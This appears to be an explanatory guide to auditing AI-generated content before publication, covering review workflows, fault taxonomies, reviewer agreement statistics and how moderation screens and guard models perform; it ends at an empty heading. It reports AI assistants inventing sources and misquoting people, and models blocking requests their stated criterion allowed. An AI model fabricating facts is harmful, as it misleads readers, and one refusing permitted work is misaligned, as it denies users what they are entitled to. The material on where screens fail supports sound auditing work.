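# Auditing machine-generated content before publication: what audits check and what they miss

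## What it means to audit generated content before publication

A pre-publication audit is any systematic check of machine-generated content, or of the system that makes it, before the public sees the result. The content can be text, images, audio or video. It comes from a generative model, a program that produces new material in response to an instruction called a prompt. News organisations, retailers and software companies all run these audits to find faults, meaning anything in an output that breaks the publisher's own rules. Examples include a slur, a wrong date, and a product description that misleads the buyer even though every word is true.

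The practice descends partly from editorial checking at newspapers, where someone other than the writer reads a story before it runs. That duty remains when a machine does the writing. Steigenberger's *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* describes the position of IPSO, a regulator of the British press, that its Editors' Code applies to all published content, whatever tools were used to make it. The code's first clause requires publishers to take care over accuracy.

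The other origin of content auditing is factory inspection. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig popularised the method of judging a whole batch from a random sample, and the American military first applied it to bullets in the Second World War, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. Testing destroyed the bullets, so the military could not test them all, but testing none risked failures in battle. Reading a summary does not destroy it, but NIST also gives reasons for sampling that do not depend on destruction, which are that inspecting everything costs too much or takes too long. Both apply to generated text, because a model writes faster than anyone can read.

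### Checking the item and checking the system

An item check examines a single output to determine whether it should be published. The BBC's "At a glance" summaries, which are short bullet points at the top of longer news stories, go through this kind of check. In the pilot announced in June 2025, journalists generate each summary with a single approved prompt, then review and edit it before publication, according to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025).

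In a release test, people check a sample of outputs to decide whether a model or product goes live. For example, testers at The Washington Post graded AI-written podcast scripts as publishable or not before launch (Tani, *‘Iterate through’*, 2025). Researchers often use "auditing" to mean only this kind of work. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, define it as probing a system with varied inputs to bring out its failures. In the workflow they built for testing shopping assistants, software suggests test prompts, flags possible failures and drafts the report, while a person decides what counts as a failure.

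Neither form of audit can replace the other. A good result on last month's sample doesn't rule out a wrong date in a summary published this afternoon. Reading single items, however carefully, can miss patterns that appear only across many of them. In the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, explains that nobody can tell from one translated text whether a system favours male pronouns over female ones, but that the pattern is visible across 10,000 texts.

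*Governance-as-Code* (2026) describes an audit of a commercial system that wrote 3,500 marketing items a day and had a safety filter but had never been tested for bias. The auditors found that the tone of the adjectives and the density of claimed benefits in its beauty-product descriptions varied significantly with demographic characteristics. An editor could reasonably have approved any one of those descriptions, because the fault lay in the differences between them.

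Monitoring after publication, which includes complaints, reader reports and withdrawals, is separate from auditing because the public has already seen the output. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, written for developers who build on the company's models, recommends both evaluating a wide range of likely inputs and having a person watch a channel for reporting problems. The distinction is less clear when a publisher repeats its release test on a live product. Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation for Spanish speakers in the United States, does this with its chatbot, Chat Migrante. The Reuters Institute describes regular automated tests by the vendor in addition to Factchequeado's own evaluations every two weeks. This testing monitors answers already given, and also works as an audit of future answers if someone is prepared to switch the chatbot off.

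### What can wait for a reviewer and what cannot

An item check requires a finished item and time to check it before it is shown. Articles, summaries and adverts meet both conditions, as do stored answers, which are replies a company prepares in advance for common questions. Audio can be checked this way too. In a BBC trial of football audio, ChatGPT turns existing articles into a script, which a synthetic voice reads. Editorial staff check the script and the recording before publication, according to the trade magazine Broadcast. Every listener hears the same file, so one check protects all of them.

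Auditing each item before publication is harder to justify for personalised audio, because an editor who checks an episode protects only one listener and makes that person wait. The Washington Post's podcasts draw on each user's reading and listening history and change through the day, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post debuts AI-personalized podcasts to hook younger listeners*. Amazon offers Alexa users an episode on any topic within minutes of the request.

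Live chat is even harder to audit because answers are often streamed, meaning the reader sees the start of an answer before the model has finished writing it. OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* warns that partial answers are harder to evaluate, and notes that the company's moderation scores, which are automatic ratings of harmful content, arrive only once the full output is available. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes two options. The publisher can hold the answer until every check has finished, which is safer but slower, or show it immediately and run the output checks at the same time, in which case a reader may briefly see something that breaks the rules.

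AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026), documentation for Amazon's cloud service, describes a compromise: a mode that holds back one or more chunks of the answer, applies the publisher's policies to them and then releases them. This limits the wait, but the filter checks only a fragment of the answer. "The minister took the money" has a very different meaning if the next chunk begins "according to a rumour that the court rejected".

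A publisher with a busy chatbot cannot have a person review every reply, even if it holds back each answer until it is complete. It has to rely on tests before release and automatic screens while the chatbot runs. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), a model text from the American journalism institute, commits a newsroom to trying to verify anything AI-generated that readers see, but makes an exception for chatbot replies that appear without prior human review. For those replies, the newsroom promises readers safeguards, verified material and regular monitoring.

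Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has had proper human review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) list examples that fall outside this duty, including a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. This limit is a poor guide to what needs auditing, though it may be sensible for a labelling rule, because a chatbot can misinform a million people even if it answers each of them privately.

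### One summary from start to finish

Suppose a news service uses a model to write 100,000 article summaries a day, and 1 percent of them, or 1,000, are faulty. Suppose also that one of the faulty summaries repeats a mistake from a real one. In March 2025, the financial news company Bloomberg published a correct article about President Trump's car tariffs under an AI-written summary that gave the wrong timing for a broader tariff action, according to New York Times reporting relayed in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025).

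At generation, the model receives the article and the prompt and writes three fluent bullet points that sound like the article. A screen, which is an automatic classifier or rule that flags outputs likely to be faulty, then checks them for slurs, threats and sexual content. The summary is about tariffs and contains none of these, so it passes. This is the correct result for this screen, which does not check for wrong dates.

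The next step is the claim check, in which software splits the summary into separate statements and looks for support for each one in the article. Here the dates disagree, so the summary goes to a person. Such checks can have more outcomes than pass and fail. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (2026), which proposes a way to catch AI search answers that omit their sources' material ties, allows four: pass the answer, add context, send it for review, or abstain. A pass under that scheme means only that the answer met the configured requirement for the case observed, not that the source is independent or reliable. Most checks are similarly limited, so a summary that passes a screen for offensive language may still be inaccurate.

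At human review, someone opens the article, finds the correct date and fixes the bullet point. In Europe, the law partly determines how thorough this review must be. For a review to count towards the labelling exemption, the European Commission expects people with relevant knowledge and judgement to examine the substance deliberately, with fact-checking as the minimum. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not qualify.

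A reviewer cannot settle every case. The article itself may be unclear about the date, or the summary may accuse a named official of lying. Escalation means passing such a case to a stronger checker, a specialist or someone with the authority to stop publication. The published summary should be the same text that they approved. If software rewrites it after sign-off, say to fit a phone screen, the approval no longer covers what readers see. The Commission likewise takes the legal view that a substantive AI change after the review voids the exemption.

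If all of this fails, only correction remains. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Bloomberg's journalists can remove a summary before or after publication, and that they had taken down one that wrongly described the United Steelworkers as opposing a mill owner's plans. Each correction fixes one item and gives the publisher an example of an error its checks missed.

### Counting what a check gets right

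A check can go wrong in two ways. It can let a faulty output through to publication, which is a missed fault, or it can flag or block an acceptable one, which is a false alarm. Suppose the invented service buys a better screen, one that covers every kind of fault in its rules. It flags 90 percent of the faulty summaries and, by mistake, 2 percent of the acceptable ones. On an ordinary day the results look like this:

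| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,880 | 97,120 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of faulty outputs that the check catches, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90 percent. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are faulty, here 900 out of 2,880, or about 31 percent. More than two of every three summaries that reach a reviewer therefore have nothing wrong with them. The screen is still worth using because it greatly reduces the reading. At two minutes a summary, it would take more than 400 people working an eight-hour shift to read all 100,000, but only 12 to read the flagged ones.

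Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are faulty before any check, in this case 1 percent, and it strongly affects precision. If the model improved until only 100 summaries a day were faulty, the same screen would catch 90 of them and raise 1,998 false alarms. Its precision would fall to about 4 percent even though the screen had not changed, and reviewers would spend nearly the whole day looking at good summaries.

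Accuracy is also a useless measure of a check when bad summaries are rare. A check that passed everything unread would be correct for 99 percent of the invented service's summaries, but its recall would be zero. Bloomberg defended its summaries by telling The New York Times that 99 percent of them met its editorial standards. That may well be true, but at that rate a service publishing 100,000 summaries a day would still publish 1,000 bad ones.

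Recall is the measure a publisher most needs and the hardest to get. Reviewers can work out precision as they go, because they already read the flagged outputs and can count how many were faulty. To measure recall, they would also have to find the missed faults, which are among the outputs that nobody looked at again. By late March 2025 Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen of that year's summaries, according to the report that Roush relayed. Someone has to notice an error before it can be corrected, so three dozen is a minimum for the number of faulty summaries. At the invented service, the 100 missed faults are among 97,120 summaries that passed, and a person looking for them would read about 970, on average, for each one found.

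## What reviewers look for and how they decide what fails

Two careful people can read the same summary and disagree about whether it is offensive or misleading. The invented news service's figures don't account for this, because they are based on everyone agreeing which 1,000 summaries are faulty. Publishers try to reduce such disagreement by writing down what fails.

### From a principle to a rule

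OpenAI warns in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules. This can lead to gaps in protection, inconsistent enforcement or filters that block too much.

Written policies tend to share a layout. LM Studio's *OpenAI gpt-oss-safeguard* offers a policy template for a model that judges content against whatever policy the publisher supplies. The template defines key terms, then lists what violates the policy and what does not. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a set of notes on the same model, recommends adding four to six short, correctly labeled examples, leaving out soft words such as "generally", and providing a route to manual review where the policy's author expects ambiguity.

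Suppose the news service starts with the rule "summaries must be respectful". In a usable version, a summary might fail if it calls a person or group stupid, dirty or inferior in the publisher's own voice, and pass if it quotes such a remark and names the speaker, and the story can't be told without the remark. A bullet point that repeats a politician's insult without quotation marks would be a borderline case that fails. If the reviewer can't tell from the article who made the remark, the summary goes to an editor.

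Rules like these are deliberately blunt. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small language model for labelling content, explains that large platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion, so that different reviewers reach the same verdict. The rules then grow as their writers try to cover more edge cases.

When a language model applies a precisely worded rule, minor changes in the wording can alter its verdict on the same content, according to *Case as Judge* (2026). The paper proposes using a library of past cases instead. Software finds the stored cases that closely resemble a new item, and each counts as one vote on the verdict. The publisher changes the policy by relabeling cases.

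Concrete cases can also expose a vague rule before anyone uses it. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures ambiguity by how much people would disagree when applying a rule to specific situations. To produce these situations, a model takes two versions of a rule and writes short scenarios that comply with one but violate the other. An editor could test a draft policy the same way, and the scenarios colleagues disagree on would show where it needs clarifying.

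Reviewers need to know what to do when they are unsure. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how models moderate posts that combine images and text, treats a case as underdetermined, or sends it to an adjudicator, if the answer depends on intent, identity or history that nobody can see. The Washington Post was stricter and told testers to fail its podcast scripts when in doubt. Under that rule, testers miss fewer faults but raise more false alarms.

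### Grading offensive content

Microsoft sorts harmful text and images into four main categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grades each as safe, low, medium or high. Its documentation gives an example text for every level. In the hate category, telling someone that they are stupid and that you hate them is rated low. The stereotype that old people should not be hired to work with computers is rated medium, and a call to wipe out an identity group is rated high.

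The publisher then sets a threshold, and the filter flags everything at or above it. The documentation describes the "low" threshold as the least restrictive setting, although it flags the most content. A publisher who relied on that description to choose a lenient filter would get the strictest one.

A ready-made scale may also differ from a publisher's own standards. In its violence category, Microsoft rates historical references to the Holocaust that don't endorse it as medium, and the claim that physical punishment doesn't harm children as low. A publisher that flags everything rated medium or higher would therefore flag an article marking a Holocaust anniversary but not parenting advice that defends physical punishment as harmless.

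Other lists are longer. *OutSafe-Bench* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses nine categories, including privacy, copyright and false information, and China's national standard lists 31 types of risk. More categories help reviewers record what went wrong, particularly since one output can break several rules at once, but they don't define how serious a problem must be for the output to fail.

### The ways a text can mislead

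Reviewers need a detailed list of the ways content can mislead, because different faults call for different checks. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published one as the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). Its examples come from answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in mid-2025.

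An invented fact has no basis in any source. When asked whether Turkey was in the EU, ChatGPT linked to a Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Neither the article nor an official policy of that name exists.

Quotations can be missing from the cited source, credited to the wrong person, or reworded. Perplexity supplied quotations from a trade union and from Birmingham City Council that were not in the sources it cited. ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, said this. It also quoted Justin Trudeau on a "stupid trade war" when he had said "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, so a reviewer has to find the original words, because a search for the phrase alone might make the quotation seem accurate.

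A statement may be true even if its cited source is wrong. Gemini reported that Denmark and Greenland had consistently said Greenland was not for sale, but it cited a link to another Gemini chat. The linked chat is only more output from the same product, so it is not evidence for the statement.

Copilot presented opinion as fact when it repeated the White House's explanation of its tariff calculations as if it were undisputed, although several economists had refuted it. Adding "according to the White House" would have fixed much of the problem.

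Software that only compares an answer with its cited source can miss outdated claims. Copilot accurately cited a 2023 article when it wrote that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, but Sweden joined in 2024, bringing the total to 32. The EBU told journalists in its study to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant wrote it. That was fair to the assistants, but a company that stores answers for later use should judge them by the facts on the day a customer reads them.

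Omission can mislead even when every number is right. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analysed in 2024. According to the source, only 29 of the 219 had enough data to judge. Climate change had therefore intensified 86 percent of the events that could be judged, but a reader of ChatGPT's answer would infer 11 percent. To catch this, a reviewer has to read the source and check what the output left out, which is also why software has difficulty detecting omissions.

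### Faults that no single output shows

In October 2023, Microsoft's news aggregator placed an AI-generated poll beside a Guardian article about a woman found dead at a school in Australia. The poll asked readers what they thought had caused her death, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches probe after AI poll on woman's death sparks blowback* (2023). Readers assumed that the Guardian and the article's author were responsible and attacked them in the comments. Microsoft removed the poll and turned off AI-generated polls on all news articles.

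The problem with the poll was where it appeared. Its question contained no slur or false statement and would have been harmless beside a review of a detective drama. A reviewer who sees only the poll's text in a queue is unlikely to catch this kind of fault, so reviewers need to see the page as readers will. The rules also have to cover combinations of content, for instance by banning polls beside any report of a death.

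Aggregate faults, such as the skewed pronouns in the BBC's example of 10,000 translations, appear only across many outputs. One way to find them is to count. For *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people with experience of auditing AI. One had generated about 30 images for each of ten occupations, from janitor to CEO, and used a second AI model to record the apparent demographics of the people in them.

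Counting works only if the auditor knows what to count, and the auditors interviewed usually just looked at the images. People who know a stereotype from experience may see what others overlook. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 25 people with disabilities reviewed generated images and found that the models tended to show disabled people as lonely, sad wheelchair users. Automatic labeling also introduces errors. Another of the five auditors estimated that such tools are about 90 percent accurate, which would mean roughly three wrong labels in every 30 images.

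An audit can instead change one detail and compare the results. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, gives an AI moderator a report about someone who made an off-hand comment at a public meeting. Some attendees felt uncomfortable, and the post drew 12 complaints. The moderator must recommend removing the post, keeping it or sending it for human review, and only the phrase that identifies the speaker changes between versions. The case is deliberately borderline between "review" and "keep", so either recommendation is defensible on its own, but choosing "review" more often for Muslim speakers than for others would show bias.

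### Pass or fail, or a score

Publication is a yes-or-no decision, so reviewers who use a grading scale must decide which grades fail. That choice can change the result enormously. In EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the study behind the toolkit, journalists rated 2,709 answers on criteria such as accuracy, sourcing and context. For each criterion, they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The study found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers and an issue of some kind in 81 percent, so counting minor issues as failures would almost double the failure rate.

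A single verdict also doesn't show why an answer failed. Gemini did worst overall, with significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, mainly because 72 percent had serious sourcing problems. But it had the fewest significant accuracy issues of the four assistants, at about 14 percent of answers compared with ChatGPT's 20 percent. Someone who saw only the overall result would probably try to fix Gemini's accuracy instead of its sourcing.

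Scores preserve more detail, but averaging them can lose it. Yan and colleagues score each kind of risk from 0 to 10, and the best model in their 2025 tests averaged 0.74. That average could mean that every output was very slightly risky, or that about 7 percent scored 10 and the rest scored zero. A publisher could accept the first pattern but should not launch with the second. It is better to keep the score for each criterion, set the failing threshold before looking at the results, and count how many outputs cross it.

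### Measuring disagreement between reviewers

A scale is useful only if different reviewers apply it the same way. The EBU study involved 271 journalists, who received written and video briefings with examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues. Project teams then checked whether each significant issue had clear evidence and the right classification, and compared similar cases. These checks are a good way to catch reviewers who are too harsh, but are less likely to catch lenient ones, because an answer they wrongly passed has no significant issue to check.

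The simplest measure of consistency is the share of items on which two reviewers agree, but it flatters them when faults are rare. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 1,000 items:

| | Second reviewer fails | Second reviewer passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer fails | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| First reviewer passes | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 940 items, or 94 percent. Yet each reviewer passes 95 percent of everything, so they would agree most of the time even if they never read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible:

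kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both reviewers would fail an item 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time and both would pass it 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.37, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It is this low because, of the 80 items in the table that at least one reviewer failed, both failed only 20.

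Kappa depends on how common faults are as well as on the reviewers. If the reviewers still disagreed on 60 items but each failed half of all the items, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.88. Publishers should therefore look at the full table as well as the kappa, and be wary of comparing kappas from tests with very different fault rates.

Kappa is sometimes low in practice. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), annotators reviewed cases where two AI models had reached different decisions under the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. The annotators' kappa was 0.27 on which decision was better and 0.25 on which model had better support from the policy. The cases were chosen to be hard, so these figures probably understate how well the same people would agree on ordinary posts.

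A low kappa isn't enough to tell why two reviewers disagreed. The quickest way to find out is to ask both to explain their decisions on the items they disagreed about. If they understood the rule differently, someone should rewrite it. If one of them missed a wrong date, they can resolve the disagreement by checking the evidence. They may still disagree about whether something is offensive, even after reading the same rule with equal care.

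### Take the majority or keep the disagreement

Such disagreement mostly doesn't follow demographic lines, so a publisher can't rely on recruiting one reviewer from each group to capture it. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of texts that many people had rated for offensiveness. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in how people rated the same text. Pairs of raters agreed 63 to 71 percent of the time, and sharing a demographic group changed that by at most 3.1 percentage points.

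Small average differences between groups of raters can still matter a lot for particular items. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated the common practice of averaging three to five ratings into one verdict on a generated image and its prompt. The simulations found 24 to 28 cases of bias that South Asian, Latinx and Black raters flagged but other groups marked safe. A panel without those raters would approve these items, though the simulations don't show how common such cases are because the method searched for them.

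Outsiders are sometimes more sensitive than the people a text is about. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than group members did, but rated content about Asians as less toxic. Members of the same group also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), which concerns slurs that communities have reclaimed, argues that comparing insiders with outsiders misses the range of views within an identity group.

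Taking the majority verdict is practical because it is cheap, gives every item a verdict, and prevents one unusual reviewer from blocking publication. But it works badly for content that offends a minority. Suppose one reader in ten would find an item insulting. If the publisher picks five reviewers at random, there is a 59 percent chance that none of them will object, and a less than 1 percent chance that at least three will, which is the number needed to fail the item. Hiring more reviewers makes this worse, because a larger panel is even more likely to have a majority that sees no problem.

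The other response is to record the disagreement and act on it. A publisher might escalate an item if two out of five reviewers fail it, or if most reviewers from the group it describes do. *The Gray Area* (2026) supports sending disputed cases to people who can discuss them. It found that Reddit moderators contradicted one another on about one decision in seven, and that language models did substantially worse on those cases than on undisputed ones.

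Keeping a record of reviewers' disagreement takes more work, since each item needs several ratings and somebody must still make the final decision. For a busy item check, a majority verdict with a low bar for escalation is probably the most a publisher can manage. A release test covers far fewer outputs and affects everything the system will publish later, so there the publisher should keep the individual ratings and look at who objected. Neither approach suits factual faults. A summary fails if one reviewer has opened the article and found a different date, even if the other four passed it.

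## Automatic screening for offensive content

The invented news service can't have even one person review each of its 100,000 daily summaries, but it can screen them all automatically and have reviewers read only the ones the screen flags. This screen is often the only check for offensive content that an item gets, so most of what it misses reaches readers.

### From an output to a decision

OpenAI's free moderation service is a typical screen. The publisher's software sends it a text or an image, and it returns a score from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, such as hate, harassment and graphic violence. According to OpenAI, each score is the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. The score doesn't measure severity, so a mild but unmistakable insult could score higher than a veiled threat.

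The publisher then sets a threshold. *OpenAI moderation guardrail*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, describes a tool, built on this service, that takes the highest score in any category and by default rejects anything above 0.5. A publisher can lower the threshold to stop borderline content as well.

With two thresholds, the news service might publish anything that scores below 0.5, send anything between 0.5 and 0.8 to a person, and block the rest. It would probably need different thresholds for different categories. One of OpenAI's examples, a frame from a war film, scores above 0.8 for violence, so a service that blocked everything above 0.8 would lose a lot of ordinary war coverage.

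Offensive content can still get a low score. OpenAI's service checks for hate and harassment only in text, so an image sent alone scores zero for both, whatever it shows. If the moderation step fails, the service returns an error in place of the scores, and software that doesn't handle the error could treat the missing score as a pass. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, so a threshold that works now may need resetting later.

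### Keyword lists, classifiers and written policies

A keyword list is the simplest screen. An output that contains a listed word fails, and any other output passes. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined a list of sexual terms that developers have used to clean training data, and cited earlier findings that such lists also remove the work of sex educators and harmless mentions of body parts. A short list still makes sense for the few words a publisher would not print in any context, because anyone can see why it flagged an item.

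A classifier trained on examples that people have labelled can flag a sentence with no banned word in it. But if many of the hateful examples mention an ethnic group, the classifier may treat the group's name as a sign of hate. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The company generated sentences that call something selfish or foolish, some about a demographic group and some about an object such as a black blanket, and labelled only those about groups as hateful. Adding 69,000 examples raised an earlier version's score for detecting hate from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is perfect and the score averages precision over all levels of recall. On the same measure, the 2024 version scores 0.95 for sexual content but only 0.64 for threatening harassment.

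Guard models are language models trained further to sort content by type of harm. A publisher that installs one usually gets the developer's list of harms too. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guards on 257,210 web sentences that older filters had passed. About two-thirds of the flags from Meta's Llama Guard concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three-quarters of those from MD-Judge, an academic guard, concerned toxicity and how the text represents people. A publisher worried about insults would get very different results from the two.

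The other option is to give a language model the publisher's own policy along with each item. The publisher can then change a rule just by editing the text. Detailed rules help a lot. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found that adding them to bare category definitions roughly halved how often models flagged posts. But models don't necessarily use every rule. When the researchers asked Google's Gemma 4 to cite the rules behind its decisions, it never cited half of the 177 rules in Bluesky's policy, though some of those may not have applied to any post in the test. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that models sometimes applied general caution instead of the stated criterion and blocked requests that the criterion allowed. A news service's screen could therefore flag crime reporting even if its policy permits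 it.

These models are also slow. With the full policy, Gemma 4 processed about 49 posts a minute, so 100,000 would take about 34 hours. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, its policy-reading model, says the company uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its own internal version examines. It adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that works from the policy alone. For a high-volume publisher, it probably makes sense to run a small, fast classifier on everything and a policy-reading model on doubtful items.

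### Moving the threshold

The precision of the news service's screen depends on just three numbers:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

With 90 percent recall, 1 percent prevalence and a 2 percent false-alarm rate, precision is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198), or about 31 percent. Perfect recall would raise it only to 34 percent, but halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 48 percent, because there are 99 good summaries for every bad one.

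Suppose the service tries three thresholds on the same day's output. The figures are invented, with the familiar screen in the middle row:

| Threshold | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 970 | 30 | 7,920 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 700 | 300 | 297 | 70% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 200 more faults and adds 1,683 false alarms, or about eight for each extra fault. Lowering it further to 0.3 catches only 70 more faults, with about 85 false alarms for each. Many editors would read 85 good summaries to stop a racial slur, but few would do so to stop a mildly rude remark.

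If the service blocks everything above 0.8 and sends only the middle band to people, they have 1,883 summaries to read instead of 2,880. But the service also blocks 297 good summaries that no one has read.

A screen's scores mean little by themselves. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared general-purpose models and guards on the same items and found that all six of the main general-purpose models were overconfident. Rescaling their scores corrected most of the overconfidence without changing any verdicts or the order in which the models ranked items. Publishers should therefore run the screen on their own labelled examples and count the errors at each threshold, rather than assume that a score of 0.9 means a 90 percent chance of a fault.

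Retraining a screen to reduce one kind of error can also increase the other. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual guard for model outputs, describes trying to reduce false alarms by relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe. This halved the false-alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 percentage points, apparently because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe. The eventual solution was to pair every safe response with an unsafe one that answers the same prompt in similar words, so that the guard could not infer the label from the topic alone.

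### What tests of text screens have found

Hu's test uses about 1,400 English items from seven existing collections, roughly half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, flagged 85 percent of the harmless items and missed 8 percent of the harmful ones. OLMo 2 7B, a model of similar size, made the opposite mistake, flagging only 10 percent of the harmless items but missing 54 percent of the harmful ones. The more recent GPT-5.4 mini was better balanced, flagging 10 percent of the harmless items and missing 19 percent of the harmful ones.

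All four guard models in the test raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models on average. But Llama Guard 3 missed 35 percent of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50 percent. ShieldGemma's rules cover only four types of harm, so it let through a lot of content that it was not designed to catch.

A test in which half the content is harmful makes precision look far better than it would be in use. Qwen2.5-32B, the most accurate model Hu tested, had a false-alarm rate of 19 percent and a miss rate of 9 percent. About 83 percent of its flags on the test were right, but fewer than 5 percent would be right at the news service, where 1 percent of the content is harmful.

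Prevalence can even change which model is preferable. Hu compares models by their expected errors, counting each missed fault as equivalent to a chosen number of false alarms. On Hu's figures, when 1 percent of items are harmful, OLMo does better than Qwen unless a missed fault is at least 19 times as bad as a false alarm, even though OLMo misses more than half of the harmful items. For a news service, a missed fault is surely much more than 19 times as bad, since a false alarm takes a couple of minutes to read and a missed fault could lead the service to publish a slur.

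Tests at natural prevalence are more useful. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* includes 1,000 random posts from Bluesky, of which human annotators judged 27 to be unsafe, and 1,000 harmless posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Gemini, Gemma and GPT received Bluesky's policy in full:

| Screen | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | Harmless organisation posts flagged |
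|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 42% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4, own rules | 9% | 42% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's rules | 16% | 50% | 4% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's rules | 7% | 96% | 7% |
| Bluesky's own service | 100% | 12% | 0% |

With only 27 unsafe posts, each one changes recall by almost four points, so only large differences between screens are informative. Shieldstral, a guard that accepts a publisher's own policy, caught nearly all the unsafe posts by flagging a third of all posts. Even the best screen missed a third of the unsafe posts. People wrote these posts, so a screen could do better or worse on generated summaries.

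The perfect precision figure for Bluesky's own service is based on about three posts. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 posts that the service had labelled and agreed with 84 percent of the labels. They estimated its recall at 22 percent from a random sample. The service combines software with human moderators, so adding people to an automatic screen may not be enough to raise recall to an acceptable level.

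Screens are easier to compare at a fixed false-alarm rate, because a screen can always raise its recall by flagging more. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that a guard built for finance, healthcare and law caught 86.2 percent of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. That is close to the result for the news service's hypothetical screen, but it was measured on specialist requests to a chatbot, not on text ready for publication.

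A good overall score can also hide poor results on rare kinds of violation. In *GMP* (2026), a test where one item can break several rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.79 on a measure that combines precision and recall when every violation counted equally, but 0.54 when every category did. The second score was lower because the model did well on common violations such as insults and badly on rarer ones such as discrimination against disabled people.

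### Screening images and video

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test with 3,112 prompts designed to produce images that break the company's rules. Another model judged each image ten times and, by consensus, marked 685 as violations. The screen that examines finished images caught 598 of these, a recall of 87.3 percent. The true recall may be lower, because the test doesn't count violations that both the judging model and the screen missed.

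The successor version did slightly better overall, but its results vary widely by category. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, 1.09 percent of adversarial prompts to its Sunburst model resulted in the user seeing an unsafe image. Most of the other prompts produced a safe image. When those are excluded, about 5 percent of the unsafe cases got past the screens. That share was under 1 percent for sexual content and about 22 percent for content about violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, although the card warns that sample sizes vary by category.

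Neither card reports how many acceptable images the screens blocked. Without that number, a publisher can't tell whether 87 percent recall is good, because a screen that blocked every image would also catch every offensive one and reach 100 percent.

For video, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* describes running safety models on frames from the output, a transcript of the audio and written descriptions of the scenes. Yan and colleagues built their test set in a similar way, taking one frame per second from videos and transcribing the speech in separate audio clips. Breaking a video down like this lets a publisher reuse its existing screens for images and text, but loses some of the meaning. For example, if a speaker says "what a hero" with a sneer, the transcript won't show the tone.

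### Ordinary content that screens misjudge

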